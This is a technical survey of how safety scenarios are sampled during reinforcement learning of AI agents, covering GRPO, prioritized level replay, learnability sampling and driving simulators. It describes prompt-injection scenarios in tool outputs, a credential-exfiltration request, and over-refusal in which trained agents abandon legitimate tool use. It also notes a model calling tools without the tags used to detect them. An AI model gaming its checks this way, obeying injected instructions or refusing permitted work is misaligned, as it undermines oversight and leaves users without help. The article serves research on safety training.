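# Sampling Safety Scenarios by Current Failure During Agent Reinforcement Learning

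## How agent safety training draws its episodes

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the system's parameters are updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use this method to train AI agents, which *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes as foundation models, usually large language models, combined with planning, memory and tools such as browsers and code runners. An agent that can delete files or move money can do harm that a chatbot can't, so part of its training concerns safety. The agent practises on situations where a wrong tool call would hurt someone and earns reward for handling them well.

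Developers keep these practice situations, or scenarios, in a pool and sort them into risk categories by the kind of harm or attack each one tests. An agent rarely learns every category at the same speed. It may soon refuse nearly all plainly criminal requests but still obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The simplest approach is a fixed mixture, in which developers set each category's share of the practice before training and keep it constant. The alternative is to track which categories the agent currently fails and give those more practice.

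It is not clear whether training an agent more often on the safety scenarios it currently fails works, though the idea is intuitive. No published experiment seems to compare such sampling schemes directly across the risk categories of a language-model agent. The evidence comes mostly from related problems such as video-game levels, driving simulators and mathematical reasoning.

### The loop, in one sandbox

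A scenario consists of a task, the tools for it and a starting state. An episode is one complete attempt at a scenario. At the end of each episode, a judge, which may be a program or another language model, decides whether the agent behaved safely, and the verdict sets the reward. The pass rate, p, is the share of recent episodes that the judge passed, and the failure rate is 1 − p.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of an episode, though it tests agents and does not train them. An agent handles building permits. According to a summary, one permit has passed every inspection, and a user presses the agent to close the file. The agent looks up the source records and finds a fire-safety reinspection still pending, but two turns later it closes the permit anyway. The judge reads the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and marks the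 episode unsafe. The closing message alone would have given the judge little evidence.

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) built a simple sandbox for training agents. They sort user prompts into three classes, each with its own rule. The agent should execute a benign request at once (reserve a library book), refuse a malicious one (extract all the cloud credentials and email them to me), and verify a sensitive one (delete a directory), which could cause harm even if the user means none. Tools come in the same three classes. A malicious tool returns text with hidden instructions that steer the agent towards a dangerous call, and the agent should then alert the user and wait for confirmation.

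A language model wrote 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs for the pool. Sha and colleagues filtered them, spot-checked the remainder by hand and balanced the classes. An episode then goes like this:

1. The agent reads a prompt and a description of its tools, and starts to write.
2. When it writes a tool call, generation pauses. The sandbox checks that the tool exists, runs it and returns the result.
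3. When the agent asks the user to confirm something, the sandbox returns a random yes or no.
4. When the agent finishes, a set of rules computes the reward.
5. An update shifts the policy (the agent's way of choosing what to write next) towards the rewarded behaviour, and new episodes begin.

The reward is a product of checks, so one failed check brings it to zero. Every episode must end properly and keep its reasoning inside matching tags. For a benign prompt, the model must also make a well-formed tool call without asking for confirmation. For a sensitive prompt, it must ask for confirmation, then act if and only if the answer is yes. Banning tool calls was not enough for malicious prompts, because the model could still try to invoke tools without the tags used to detect them, so Sha and colleagues trained a classifier to check that the final answer was a refusal.

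Sha and colleagues trained one version of each model on user-side threats alone and another on both user-side and tool-side threats. On InjecAgent, a public test of attacks hidden in tool outputs where lower scores are safer, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 12.4 before training, 51.4 after user-side training and 3.0 after training on both. Training on user-side threats alone apparently made it far worse at resisting tool-side attacks. The 7-billion-parameter model did not show the same pattern, scoring 36.8, 26.7 and 28.3. On Agent SafetyBench, their test of user-side threats where higher scores are safer, adding the tool-side material cut the larger model's score from 88.8 to 43.5 and the smaller model's from 69.9 to 50.1. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the scenario mixture, since the second version also trained on different rewards, but the results suggest that the mixture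 matters considerably.

Benign requests belong in the mixture for the same reason. The larger model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 95.5 to 67.3, although Sha and colleagues write that general performance does not degrade significantly. An agent that refuses or abandons legitimate requests (over-refusal) can still score well on harmful prompts, and only benign episodes penalise it for doing so.

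Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used a much less even pool in *RUBAS*, with 2,000 harmful scenarios, 235 sensitive ones and 118 benign ones (5% of the total). Neither group reports changing its proportions during training.

Failure rates vary widely even when each type of risk has the same number of scenarios. Jia and colleagues wrote 67 scenarios for each of 16 risk subcategories and ran 12 agents through them. The average failure rate was 47.1%, but it reached 77.9% where the context was misleading and 71.5% in long multi-step tasks, and was much lower where the agent only had to accept an interruption. Failure rates varied even more between agents, from under 10% to over 80%. A mixture that suits one agent would probably suit another badly, and a single agent also changes during training, which is the main reason to adjust the mixture as training proceeds.

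### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

How much an episode teaches depends on the update rule. Sha and colleagues use a clipped policy-gradient step with rewards normalised over the batch. Loye and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the workhorse of this kind of training for reasoning models. Under GRPO the agent attempts the same scenario G times, commonly eight, and the update compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ, and its advantage, the number that decides how strongly the update favours or disfavours it, is

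Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In this example, a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If four of eight attempts pass, μ and σ are both 0.5, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so the pass gets about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the formula divides zero by zero. According to *ExTra* (2026), standard practice is to set all the advantages to zero in that case. The reward then contributes no gradient. If the trainer also uses a separate penalty to keep the model close to a reference version of itself, only that penalty can still change the model.

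A group whose attempts all receive the same reward is a zero-variance group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompts" for the same thing in tool-calling agents. Bay and Yearick prove that, with pass/fail rewards, the update from a group of G attempts with k passes equals the contrast between its passing and failing attempts multiplied by σ = √(k(G − k))/G. σ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one pass in eight, and zero when all attempts pass or all fail.

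So a scenario is useful only when its group is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, all G pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. What remains is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With G = 8, about 99% of groups change the agent at p = 0.50, 57% at p = 0.10 and 8% at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, the agent runs about thirteen groups, or about a hundred episodes, for every group that changes it. This is a problem for any plan to train the agent on its weaknesses, because its weakest categories have the lowest p.

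Many groups remain unanimous even when the group size is increased. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which a language model's solve rate was known. They found that 44% of groups would be unanimous at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. For 11.2% of the problems, the model had succeeded in all or none of its 64 recorded attempts, and at those solve rates no group size yields a comparison.

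The formula rests on an idealised model. *PATS* (2026) derives it for agent training and finds the peak at p = 1/2, but notes that this doesn't justify holding every task at 50% success, because real environments have other sources of randomness and their tasks differ. The formula also assumes pass/fail rewards. Loye and colleagues instead grade each episode against a checklist (whether the tool was allowed, its arguments were safe, the reply was safe, and the agent helped), so eight unsafe attempts can still earn eight different scores. Training Qwen3-8B with the checklist lowered its average risk score from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% under a pass/fail reward adapted from Sha and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from groups of attempts that would have given no training signal under pass/fail rewards, but the checklist also rewards different things, so the comparison doesn't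 establish this.

### A sampler in four steps

An adaptive sampler wraps a second loop around the first:

1. Measure: estimate from recent episodes how the agent is doing in each category.
2. Score: turn each estimate into a priority.
3. Draw: pick the next scenarios with probabilities in proportion to the scores.
4. Update: train on the resulting episodes, and after a set number of updates go back to step 1.

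The samplers differ mainly in the second step. The most direct score is the failure rate itself. Under failure-proportional sampling, category i gets the share

(1 − pᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ).

A well-known rival is learnability, p(1 − p), which is highest where the agent passes half the time.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, run the whole loop over categories, although their model answers questions about images and their work does not concern safety. Each update uses 256 episodes, from eight attempts at each of 32 questions. Every 100 updates, they use the last 15 to estimate, for each of four categories, how much using a visual tool raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer. This effect is the main component of a category's score. The new sampling shares are an average of the old shares and the newly computed ones, subject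 to a sampling floor, a minimum share that a category keeps whatever its score. The sampler draws a category according to its share, then draws a question uniformly from that category.

Averaged over three runs, this approach scored 82.6% on perception benchmarks and 46.6% on reasoning, compared with 80.6% and 44.5% when the starting mixture stayed fixed. The gain is modest, but the floors of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% left only a quarter of the draw free to change. Measuring more often, every 10 updates, lowered the perception score to 80.2%, slightly below the fixed mixture, and used 36% more computation on attempts. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to shares that follow noisy estimates.

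Noise is also the reason to sample categories instead of single scenarios. Eight attempts at a scenario with a true pass rate of 0.10 all fail 43% of the time, so the scenario can look impossible to pass. Pooling forty such scenarios gives 320 attempts and a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But pooling hides differences between scenarios. In a category at p = 0.50, the agent may pass every scenario half the time, or it may always pass half the scenarios and always fail the rest. Nearly every group of eight is mixed in the first case, and none is in the second. *PATS* shows that P(mixed) is a concave function of p, so any spread of pass rates within a category yields fewer mixed groups than the category's average suggests. A sampler over single scenarios can find the useful ones if it has enough attempts to tell them apart.

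A trainer can also keep the draw unchanged and multiply the loss of the weak categories, so that each of their groups moves the model further. On average, doubling a category's weight moves the model as much as drawing twice as many groups from it. The two methods differ when mixed groups are rare, because a unanimous group contributes nothing at any weight, while extra draws bring extra chances of a mixed one. At p = 0.01, the chance of getting at least one mixed group is 33% with five groups and 55% with ten. However, extra draws use up episodes that other categories could have had, and weighting does not. GRPO already applies a weight of this sort when it divides by σ, so even a fixed mixture is not quite neutral between categories. Bay and Yearick calculate that this division gives a scenario at 5% or 95% more than twice the weight of one at 50%, for the same gain in pass rate.

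### Five categories

In a small invented example for comparing the samplers, an agent trains on five risk categories. All scenarios within a category have the same pass rate, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Category | p | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Even fixed mixture | Failure-proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful user requests | 0.95 | 34% | 20% | 2% |
| B: prompt injection in tool output | 0.50 | 99% | 20% | 17% |
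| C: irreversible actions without confirmation | 0.10 | 57% | 20% | 31% |
| D: the judge fails every episode | 0 | 0% | 20% | 34% |
| E: the judge tosses a coin | 0.50 | 99% | 20% | 17% |

Prompt injection, in B, means text planted in a web page, email or other tool result so that the agent will take it for an instruction. The failure rates are 0.05, 0.50, 0.90, 1.00 and 0.50, which add up to 2.95. Dividing each rate by that sum gives the last column, which adds up to 101% because of rounding.

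If the pool held only categories A, B and C, the rule would give them 3%, 34% and 62% of episodes, and 71% of all groups would be mixed, compared with 63% under an even split. People have this gain in mind when they propose the rule. With D and E in the pool, about half of all episodes go to those two categories, whose verdicts carry no information about the agent's safety. In a batch of 32 scenarios, D takes about eleven places, C ten, and B and E five each, while A gets one place every other batch. If the agent began to forget how to refuse harmful requests, roughly four episodes per batch could reveal it, compared with about fifty under the even mixture.

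Whether a sampler is worth having depends on two questions. The first is whether the weak categories, B and C here, improve faster than under a fixed mixture at equal compute. The compute must include every episode the agent runs, even those used only to measure pass rates and those the trainer discards. Results must also be reported separately for each category, because the average can rise while C stays the same. The experiment by Cui and colleagues nearly meets the first requirement (measuring pass rates added 3.6% to the compute used for the attempts). It doesn't meet the second, because its scores are averages over benchmarks, not results for each of the four categories the sampler drew from.

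The other question is what the sampler does when the reward is faulty. Categories D and E are extreme cases, but milder faults are common. Jia and colleagues had four language models judge the same episodes, and agreement between any two was mostly above 0.85, which still allows a pair to differ on one episode in seven. Category C has a pass rate of 0.10, so an error of that size could account for all its recorded passes.

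## Replaying levels by learning potential in games and robot navigation

Researchers developed many of the methods for adaptive sampling on video games, where a program can generate thousands of levels and an agent can easily replay any of them. A level is one arrangement of a game, such as a maze layout, that the program builds from a random seed. It corresponds to a scenario in safety training. Earlier work mostly sampled training levels uniformly, although a stronger agent may learn nothing from a level that helps a beginner. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) proposed sampling each level according to how much the agent could still learn from it.

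Prioritized level replay (PLR) adapts an older technique, prioritized experience replay, which stores the agent's past moves and trains it again on those whose outcomes the agent predicted worst. PLR uses past episodes only to decide which levels the agent should play again, and it trains the agent on the new attempts.

### Choosing the next level

Before each episode, the sampler either draws a new level uniformly from those the agent hasn't seen or replays an old one. In the main experiments, the probability of a replay equals the fraction of training levels the agent has already seen, so replays are rare at first and eventually make up most episodes.

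To choose among old levels, the sampler needs a score. The agents in these experiments have a value network (also known as a critic), which predicts at every step how much reward the agent will still collect. The one-step error in that prediction is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t, V(s) is the predicted value of state s, and γ discounts later rewards. PLR adds up the errors from each step onwards, takes the absolute value, and averages over the T steps of the episode:

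S = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |

λ controls how quickly later errors fade from the sum. On a level the agent always solves, the network predicts the outcome well and the score is low. The score is also low on a level the agent always fails, because the network learns to expect nothing. It should be highest on levels the agent has started to solve but can't yet solve reliably. In category D of the running example, where the judge fails every episode, the network would soon predict zero reward and be right, so PLR would give D a low priority where failure-proportional sampling gives it the highest.

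The sampler then sorts the levels by score and weights each one by its rank:

P_S(i) ∝ (1 / rank(Sᵢ))^(1/β)

A level's weight depends only on the rank of its score, and β controls how strongly the draw favours high-ranked levels. With β = 0.1, the setting for the main game results, the exponent is 10 and the second-ranked level has about a thousandth of the top level's weight. Nearly every score-based draw therefore picks the top level until a new attempt lowers its score.

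Scores also go out of date. A level's score describes the agent as it was when it last played that level, and a level that scored low long ago may have become useful, or the agent may have forgotten how to solve it. PLR therefore adds a second distribution based on staleness, the number of episodes since the level's last visit:

P_C(i) ∝ c − Cᵢ

where c is the current episode count and Cᵢ is the count when the agent last played level i. The final draw mixes the two:

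P_replay = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C

With ρ = 0.1, staleness alone determines about one replay in ten. This acts partly like a sampling floor, since a level becomes more likely to be replayed the longer it goes unsampled.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested PLR on the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 generated games. They trained a separate agent for each game on 200 levels and tested it on 100 unseen ones, with ten runs per method. PLR's average test return was 128.3% of the return under uniform sampling. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games but very uneven. The score in BigFish rose from 3.7 to 10.9, while in Maze it stayed at 5.5. On a harder version of the benchmark the average gain was 35%, and on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid mazes, it was 24%. Scores and staleness both seem necessary, because the Procgen gains appeared only when the sampler used them together.

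These results are averages over unseen levels, so they don't show whether the hardest levels improved most. The MiniGrid levels have known difficulties, and PLR sampled harder levels more often as training went on, without access to the difficulty labels. But on one of the mazes, it found no useful order for roughly the first 4,000 updates.

Researchers still use the same formula. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, apply it inside a world model, a network trained on recorded play to generate what the agent would see next. Their "levels" are starting states and episode lengths within that model. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PLR as a baseline for training robots on uneven ground, alongside a curriculum that favours the tasks with the lowest rewards. That curriculum closely resembles failure-proportional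 sampling.

### A guarantee about the worst level

The original case for PLR rested on intuition and experiments. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) identifies regret as the quantity a sampler would have to maximise to guarantee something about the trained agent. Regret is the difference between the best possible agent's return on a level and the current agent's return. With pass/fail rewards, regret is 1 − p on a level that a perfect agent always passes, where p is the current agent's probability of passing, and zero on a level that nobody can pass. Failure-proportional sampling therefore amounts to sampling by regret, provided that every scenario in the pool can be passed.

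They treat training as a game with three players. The agent tries to maximise its return, one teacher picks levels where the agent's regret is highest, and a second teacher picks levels at random. Suppose a share q of the training levels comes from the first teacher, and the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing only its own strategy. The agent's worst-case regret is then within

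2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

of the lowest achievable value, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the agent replays levels half the time, this margin is 1, which is the whole range, so the guarantee is empty.

The robust variant of PLR fixes this by updating the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only so that the sampler can score them. At equilibrium, the agent has the lowest achievable worst-case regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues don't prove that training reaches this equilibrium. The result also assumes that the sampler can measure regret, which would require knowing the best possible return on every level.

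The change still helped in practice. In a car-racing game, agents trained on random tracks and were tested on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The robust variant did significantly better than the original with half as many updates. It also beat both the original and uniform sampling on unseen mazes after an equal number of updates, although that comparison excludes the extra episodes the robust variant plays only to score levels.

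### Replay buffers full of mastered levels

Because they could not compute true regret, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used two estimates. Positive value loss counts only the errors where the agent did better than the value network predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has achieved on the level and subtracts the network's prediction. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out a weakness in each. Positive value loss favours states where the agent exceeds expectations, which seems poorly suited to finding states where it falls short. MaxMC needs enough attempts at a level for one of them to come close to the best possible return.

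In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested which levels these scores favour. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot uses laser range readings to reach a goal among obstacles. They ran the best agent they had trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels, and assembled 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, from 0 to 1. Then they ran the agent on those levels again and compared each level's score with its success rate. A good score would be highest for levels the agent sometimes but not always solves.

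MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate, so it leaned towards levels the agent could already solve rather than intermediate ones. Positive value loss favoured intermediate levels a little, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often scored just as high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that both scores are inaccurate because they rely on the value network, which predicts returns poorly when the robot sees only its surroundings.

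They also looked at the levels that each method kept for replay during training. The median success rate on levels in PLR's buffer was 0.96 when levels were scored by positive value loss and 0.98 when they were scored by MaxMC. For ACCEL, a descendant of PLR that also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels, the medians were 0.95 and 1.00. The agents were mostly replaying levels they had mastered, which may explain why neither PLR nor ACCEL beat uniform sampling when several robots shared a map.

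### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimates with learnability, p(1 − p), which needs only a success rate. They give three reasons for it:

- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to reinforce, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The product is a rough measure of expected improvement.
- In two simple learning settings, earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues proved that picking the level with the highest p(1 − p) is the same as picking the level that most improves the agent's training objective at the next step.
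- p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass/fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

The third reason connects learnability to GRPO. The variance is the square of σ, which Bay and Yearick found scales the update from a group of attempts. The variance also suggests how to extend learnability to graded rewards, and Rutherford and colleagues propose using the variance of the rewards from repeated attempts at the same level. Researchers have since applied learnability to crash scenarios for driving policies, and developers use similar reasoning when they filter prompts for reasoning models by pass-rate band.

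Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works as follows with its default settings:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the agent play each for 2,000 steps, without any updates.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 1,000 levels with the highest values.
3. For the next 50 updates, train on batches of 256 levels, half drawn uniformly from the kept levels and half newly generated.
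4. Discard the kept levels and start again.

SFL needs no staleness term because it measures every score anew in each cycle. On JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues kept 100 levels and trained only on those. These levels had an average success rate of 0.59 and an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

Pooling random levels can greatly overstate their learnability. The agent's average success rate across all the random levels that SFL examined was 0.69. Treating them as a single category would give a learnability of about 0.21, but the average learnability of the individual levels was only 0.01, because the agent solved nearly every level either every time or never.

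To test the trained agents, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every level. For each agent, they took the α% of levels on which it did worst, ran it on those levels again, and reported the new success rate. Rerunning the agent keeps bad luck in the first runs from making it look weaker than it is.

With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but SFL did better than uniform sampling, PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels for a wide range of α. In Minigrid, the methods were again similar on a hand-designed test set, and SFL was ahead on the worst levels. SFL was also ahead in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change from task to task, and in JaxNav with four robots. The single-robot and XLand-Minigrid comparisons allowed for SFL's extra computation. In the four-robot comparison,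 every method had the same number of updates, and an SFL run took about 25 hours compared with 18 for ACCEL.

This is some of the better evidence that an adaptive sampler can help where an agent is weakest, and an average over all levels would have hidden most of the gain. But the worst levels are different for every agent, so the test doesn't follow a fixed group of weak levels through training, as a test of risk categories would have to.

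The advantage also doesn't hold everywhere. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) compared PLR and SFL on Craftax, a large survival game where the agent must gather resources and make tools to survive in the deeper parts of the world. Neither beat an agent trained on a fresh random world in every episode, whose mean return was 41.59. The random seeds in Craftax change the terrain but not the skills the game requires, so choosing among them can't give the agent an easier version of a hard task. SFL also made fewer updates, because the runs it used for measurement counted towards the same budget of steps.

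Mitsides and colleagues had a language model write new levels that build on earlier ones, and replayed them using PLR's formula with learnability as the score. The mean return rose to 48.55. When they instead chose the earlier level to build on at random rather than by learnability, the mean return fell only to 46.44, but success dropped from 14.7% to 0.6% against one late-game enemy and from 11.2% to 0.1% against another. Choosing by learnability apparently helped mainly with the hardest skills.

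### Scoring by failure when every level is solvable

One experiment in *No Regrets* is directly relevant to failure-proportional sampling. Rutherford and colleagues ran the SFL procedure but scored levels by failure rate, 1 − p, instead of p(1 − p), and used only levels where they had checked that the robot could reach its goal. On such levels, 1 − p is close to true regret. This variant was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set.

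They report that the same score performed poorly when unsolvable levels were allowed in, because the sampler prioritised them. They don't plot this result, so the size of the drop is unclear. An unsolvable level's failure rate stays at 1 while solvable levels lose priority as the agent improves, so unsolvable levels make up a growing share of the sample as training continues.

So training on failures can work well if the pool contains only scenarios that the agent could pass. A navigation simulator can check this by searching for a path to the goal, but safety scenarios have no equally easy check. A developer could require that a person or a stronger agent pass each scenario at least once under the same judge, which would catch a scenario with a missing tool or a judge that fails everything. A single pass would be weak evidence that a scenario can be passed if the judge sometimes passes episodes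 by mistake.

A simpler fix is to exclude levels the agent never solves, whatever the reason. Rutherford and colleagues tried several scores that are all zero when the success rate p is 0 or 1 but differ in between. One approximates regret, so it is highest for levels the agent rarely solves. It did about as well as p(1 − p) on JaxNav but did poorly on XLand-Minigrid. Giving every sometimes-solved level the same score was worse than p(1 − p), though still better than PLR and the other regret-based methods in both environments. Excluding levels the agent never or always solves therefore seems to bring much of the benefit, and the exact shape of the score adds some more. On JaxNav, the score worked best when it peaked at a success rate of 0.6 rather than 0.5.

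Sampling by 1 − p may also have worked on solvable levels because of JaxNav's rewards. The robot gets a small reward for moving closer to the goal and a penalty for collisions, so it can learn from a level it never finishes. GRPO with pass/fail rewards gives no partial credit, so sampling by 1 − p would probably do worse there than the navigation result suggests.

### Learnability in the five categories

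Applied to the running example, learnability gives very different shares from the failure rate:

| Category | p | p(1 − p) | Failure-proportional share | Learnability share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful user requests | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 2% | 7% |
| B: prompt injection in tool output | 0.50 | 0.25 | 17% | 39% |
| C: irreversible actions without confirmation | 0.10 | 0.09 | 31% | 14% |
| D: the judge fails every episode | 0 | 0 | 34% | 0% |
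| E: the judge tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 17% | 39% |

Failure-proportional sampling wasted a third of its draws on D, and those draws can now go to other categories. With groups of eight attempts, 49% of groups are both mixed and from a category with a working judge (A, B or C), compared with 35% under failure-proportional sampling and 38% under an even mixture.

At first, C, the weakest of the working categories, gets 14% of the draw, less than its 20% under the even mixture, and its mixed groups fall from 11% to 8% of the total. C's share would grow as B improved and as C's pass rate rose towards one half, but until then sampling by learnability favours the category that is easiest to improve. A developer who regards deleting files without permission as the most serious risk might reasonably object.

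E is a bigger problem. Its share is more than double what it gets under failure-proportional sampling. Its outcome is a coin toss, so training can't move its pass rate away from one half, and its share keeps growing as the other categories improve. If A, B and C all reached a pass rate of 0.95, E would make up 64% of the draw. Mitsides and colleagues warn that a level whose outcome depends on chance can stay near a success rate of 0.5 indefinitely, and the sampler keeps choosing it. They suggest adding a measure of learning progress, which would be about zero for such a level. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their claims to deterministic environments with pass/fail outcomes.

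The older scores have the same problem. A value network would learn to predict a reward of 0.5 in category E and be off by 0.5 every time, so PLR's original score would also stay high. Even exact regret can mislead a sampler, according to *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025). If randomness or hidden information keeps the agent from reaching the best possible return, its regret on that level stays high however long it trains.

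### From simulators to language-model agents

GRPO doesn't use a value network, so a developer who trains an agent with it can't compute PLR's original score. *Avalon-M1* (2026) replaces that score with the size of the advantages within a group of attempts. With pass/fail rewards, the average distance between a group's rewards and their mean is 2p(1 − p), where p is the group's pass rate. Ranking tasks by this number gives the same order as ranking them by learnability, so the replacement brings PLR close to SFL and avoids the value-network errors that filled the robots' buffers with mastered levels. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) also uses GRPO's group advantages to set priorities for whole problems, and leaves managing exploration in large training runs to future work.

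Exact rewards are harder to replace, because a simulator can check directly whether the robot reached its goal, while a safety judge has to interpret a record of messages and tool calls. If a judge wrongly passed 10% of the episodes in an impossible category, the sampler would give that category the same priority as C.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation that measuring requires. In its JaxNav settings, SFL spends about 10 million steps on measuring for every 6.6 million on training. A full run still took only 46 minutes, compared with 42 for uniform sampling, because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel and the measuring runs need no updates. A language-model agent, by contrast, has to generate text and wait for tools at every turn. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes such multi-turn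 interactions as expensive. Attempting each of 5,000 scenarios eight times would take 40,000 episodes. At 256 episodes per update, that is about three times as many as the agent would use for the 50 updates that follow.

*Avalon-M1* scores tasks using only the attempts that training makes anyway. Many of its tasks come up just a few times in a run, so the score has to be usable after a single visit. The newest group of attempts gets 80% of the weight in a task's score, and a group with no variation in reward counts as zero. The score therefore adapts quickly, but a single unrepresentative group can distort it. An agent that passes a scenario one time in ten will often fail all eight attempts in a group, which would cut the scenario's score by four fifths. After that, the scenario's return depends largely on the staleness term, which controls only 5% of the draw.

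## Choosing crash scenarios for driving policies

A simulator detects crashes directly, so researchers who train driving policies don't need a judge to interpret what happened. *RefineDrive* (2026), for example, replays a policy's planned trajectories in a simulator and collects those that cause an at-fault collision or leave the road. Because a policy can avoid most crashes by keeping the car still, researchers also report how much of the route the car completes, with low completion being the equivalent of over-refusal.

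Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, compared four ways of sampling traffic scenarios, using the same scenario generator for each. Their own method is failure-proportional sampling with a predicted failure rate. They call it "learnability-guided", by which they mean only that the scenarios are solvable and still hard for the policy. It weights each scenario by 1 − p, rather than by the p(1 − p) that Rutherford and colleagues used.

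### Dangerous but solvable traffic

The pool starts from 480 recorded traffic scenes, each nine seconds long, of which 382 are for training and 98 for testing. A generator makes a scene more dangerous by changing the path of one nearby vehicle. Generators that only maximise the chance of a collision sometimes produce crashes that no driver could avoid, and Mei and colleagues argue that training on these teaches a policy to drive too cautiously. They built theirs as follows:

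1. A motion-forecasting model proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle.
2. A rule-based expert drives the car through each resulting scene. It knows exactly where every other vehicle will go.
3. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.
4. Fine-tuning on pairs of solvable and unsolvable paths teaches the forecasting model to prefer the solvable ones.
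5. During training, the generator picks the path most likely to make the current policy crash.

Fine-tuning reduced the number of unsolvable scenes in a test batch from 606 to 20 (about 4% to 0.1%). The average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the scenes remained roughly as dangerous. Failure-proportional sampling seemed to need this kind of solvability check in robot navigation. The check is imperfect because the expert has information about the future that the policy lacks, so a scene the expert passes could still be impossible for a policy that has to react to what it observes.

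### Predicting failure without a test drive

Driving every scene again after each change to the policy would take a lot of computation, so Mei and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the current policy would succeed. One input is a "behavioural fingerprint", the steering and acceleration the policy chooses in 149 standard situations. The network also receives 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scene, the actions the current policy would take at those moments, and estimates of how good those actions are. The estimates come from the policy's own value networks and those of two pretrained experts.

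The predictor learned from recorded drives by policies saved at different stages of training, and its parameters stayed fixed afterwards. Its accuracy was 72.9%, and of the 10% of cases where it was most confident of failure, 88.5% were failures. Removing the fingerprint lowered accuracy only to 72.8%, while removing either the sequence of value estimates or their summary statistics lowered it by about 3 percentage points. A developer using GRPO, which has no value network, would need a substitute for these estimates.

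Every 25,000 steps, the predictor estimates a success probability p̂ for each scene in the library. The sampler draws scenes in proportion to 1 − p̂. Before some episodes, the generator turns the chosen scene into a new variant and adds it to the library. The chance of generating a variant rises from zero at the start of training to 90% halfway through. The library keeps up to five variants of each original scene and drops the oldest when a sixth is added.

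### Four samplers compared

The alternatives were random sampling, a static rule that scores scenes by complexity and risk, and a history-based rule that uses the policy's past performance on each scene. The results below are means over several random seeds, each followed by its spread. Mei and colleagues don't give the number of seeds.

| Sampler | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completion, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completion, adversarial traffic |
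|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% ± 1.54 |
| Static | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 74.47% ± 2.44 | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 66.21% ± 3.69 |
| History-based | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 77.13% ± 0.69 | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 69.22% ± 1.31 |
| Predictor-based | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% ± 1.93 |

The predictor-based sampler had the best mean on all four measures, but the evidence for its advantage is weaker than it may look in the table. In normal traffic, it beat random sampling by 3 percentage points, or about three of the 98 test scenes. If each method had five seeds and the spreads are standard deviations, that gap would be about two standard errors. In adversarial traffic, the gap is smaller and the spread is wider.

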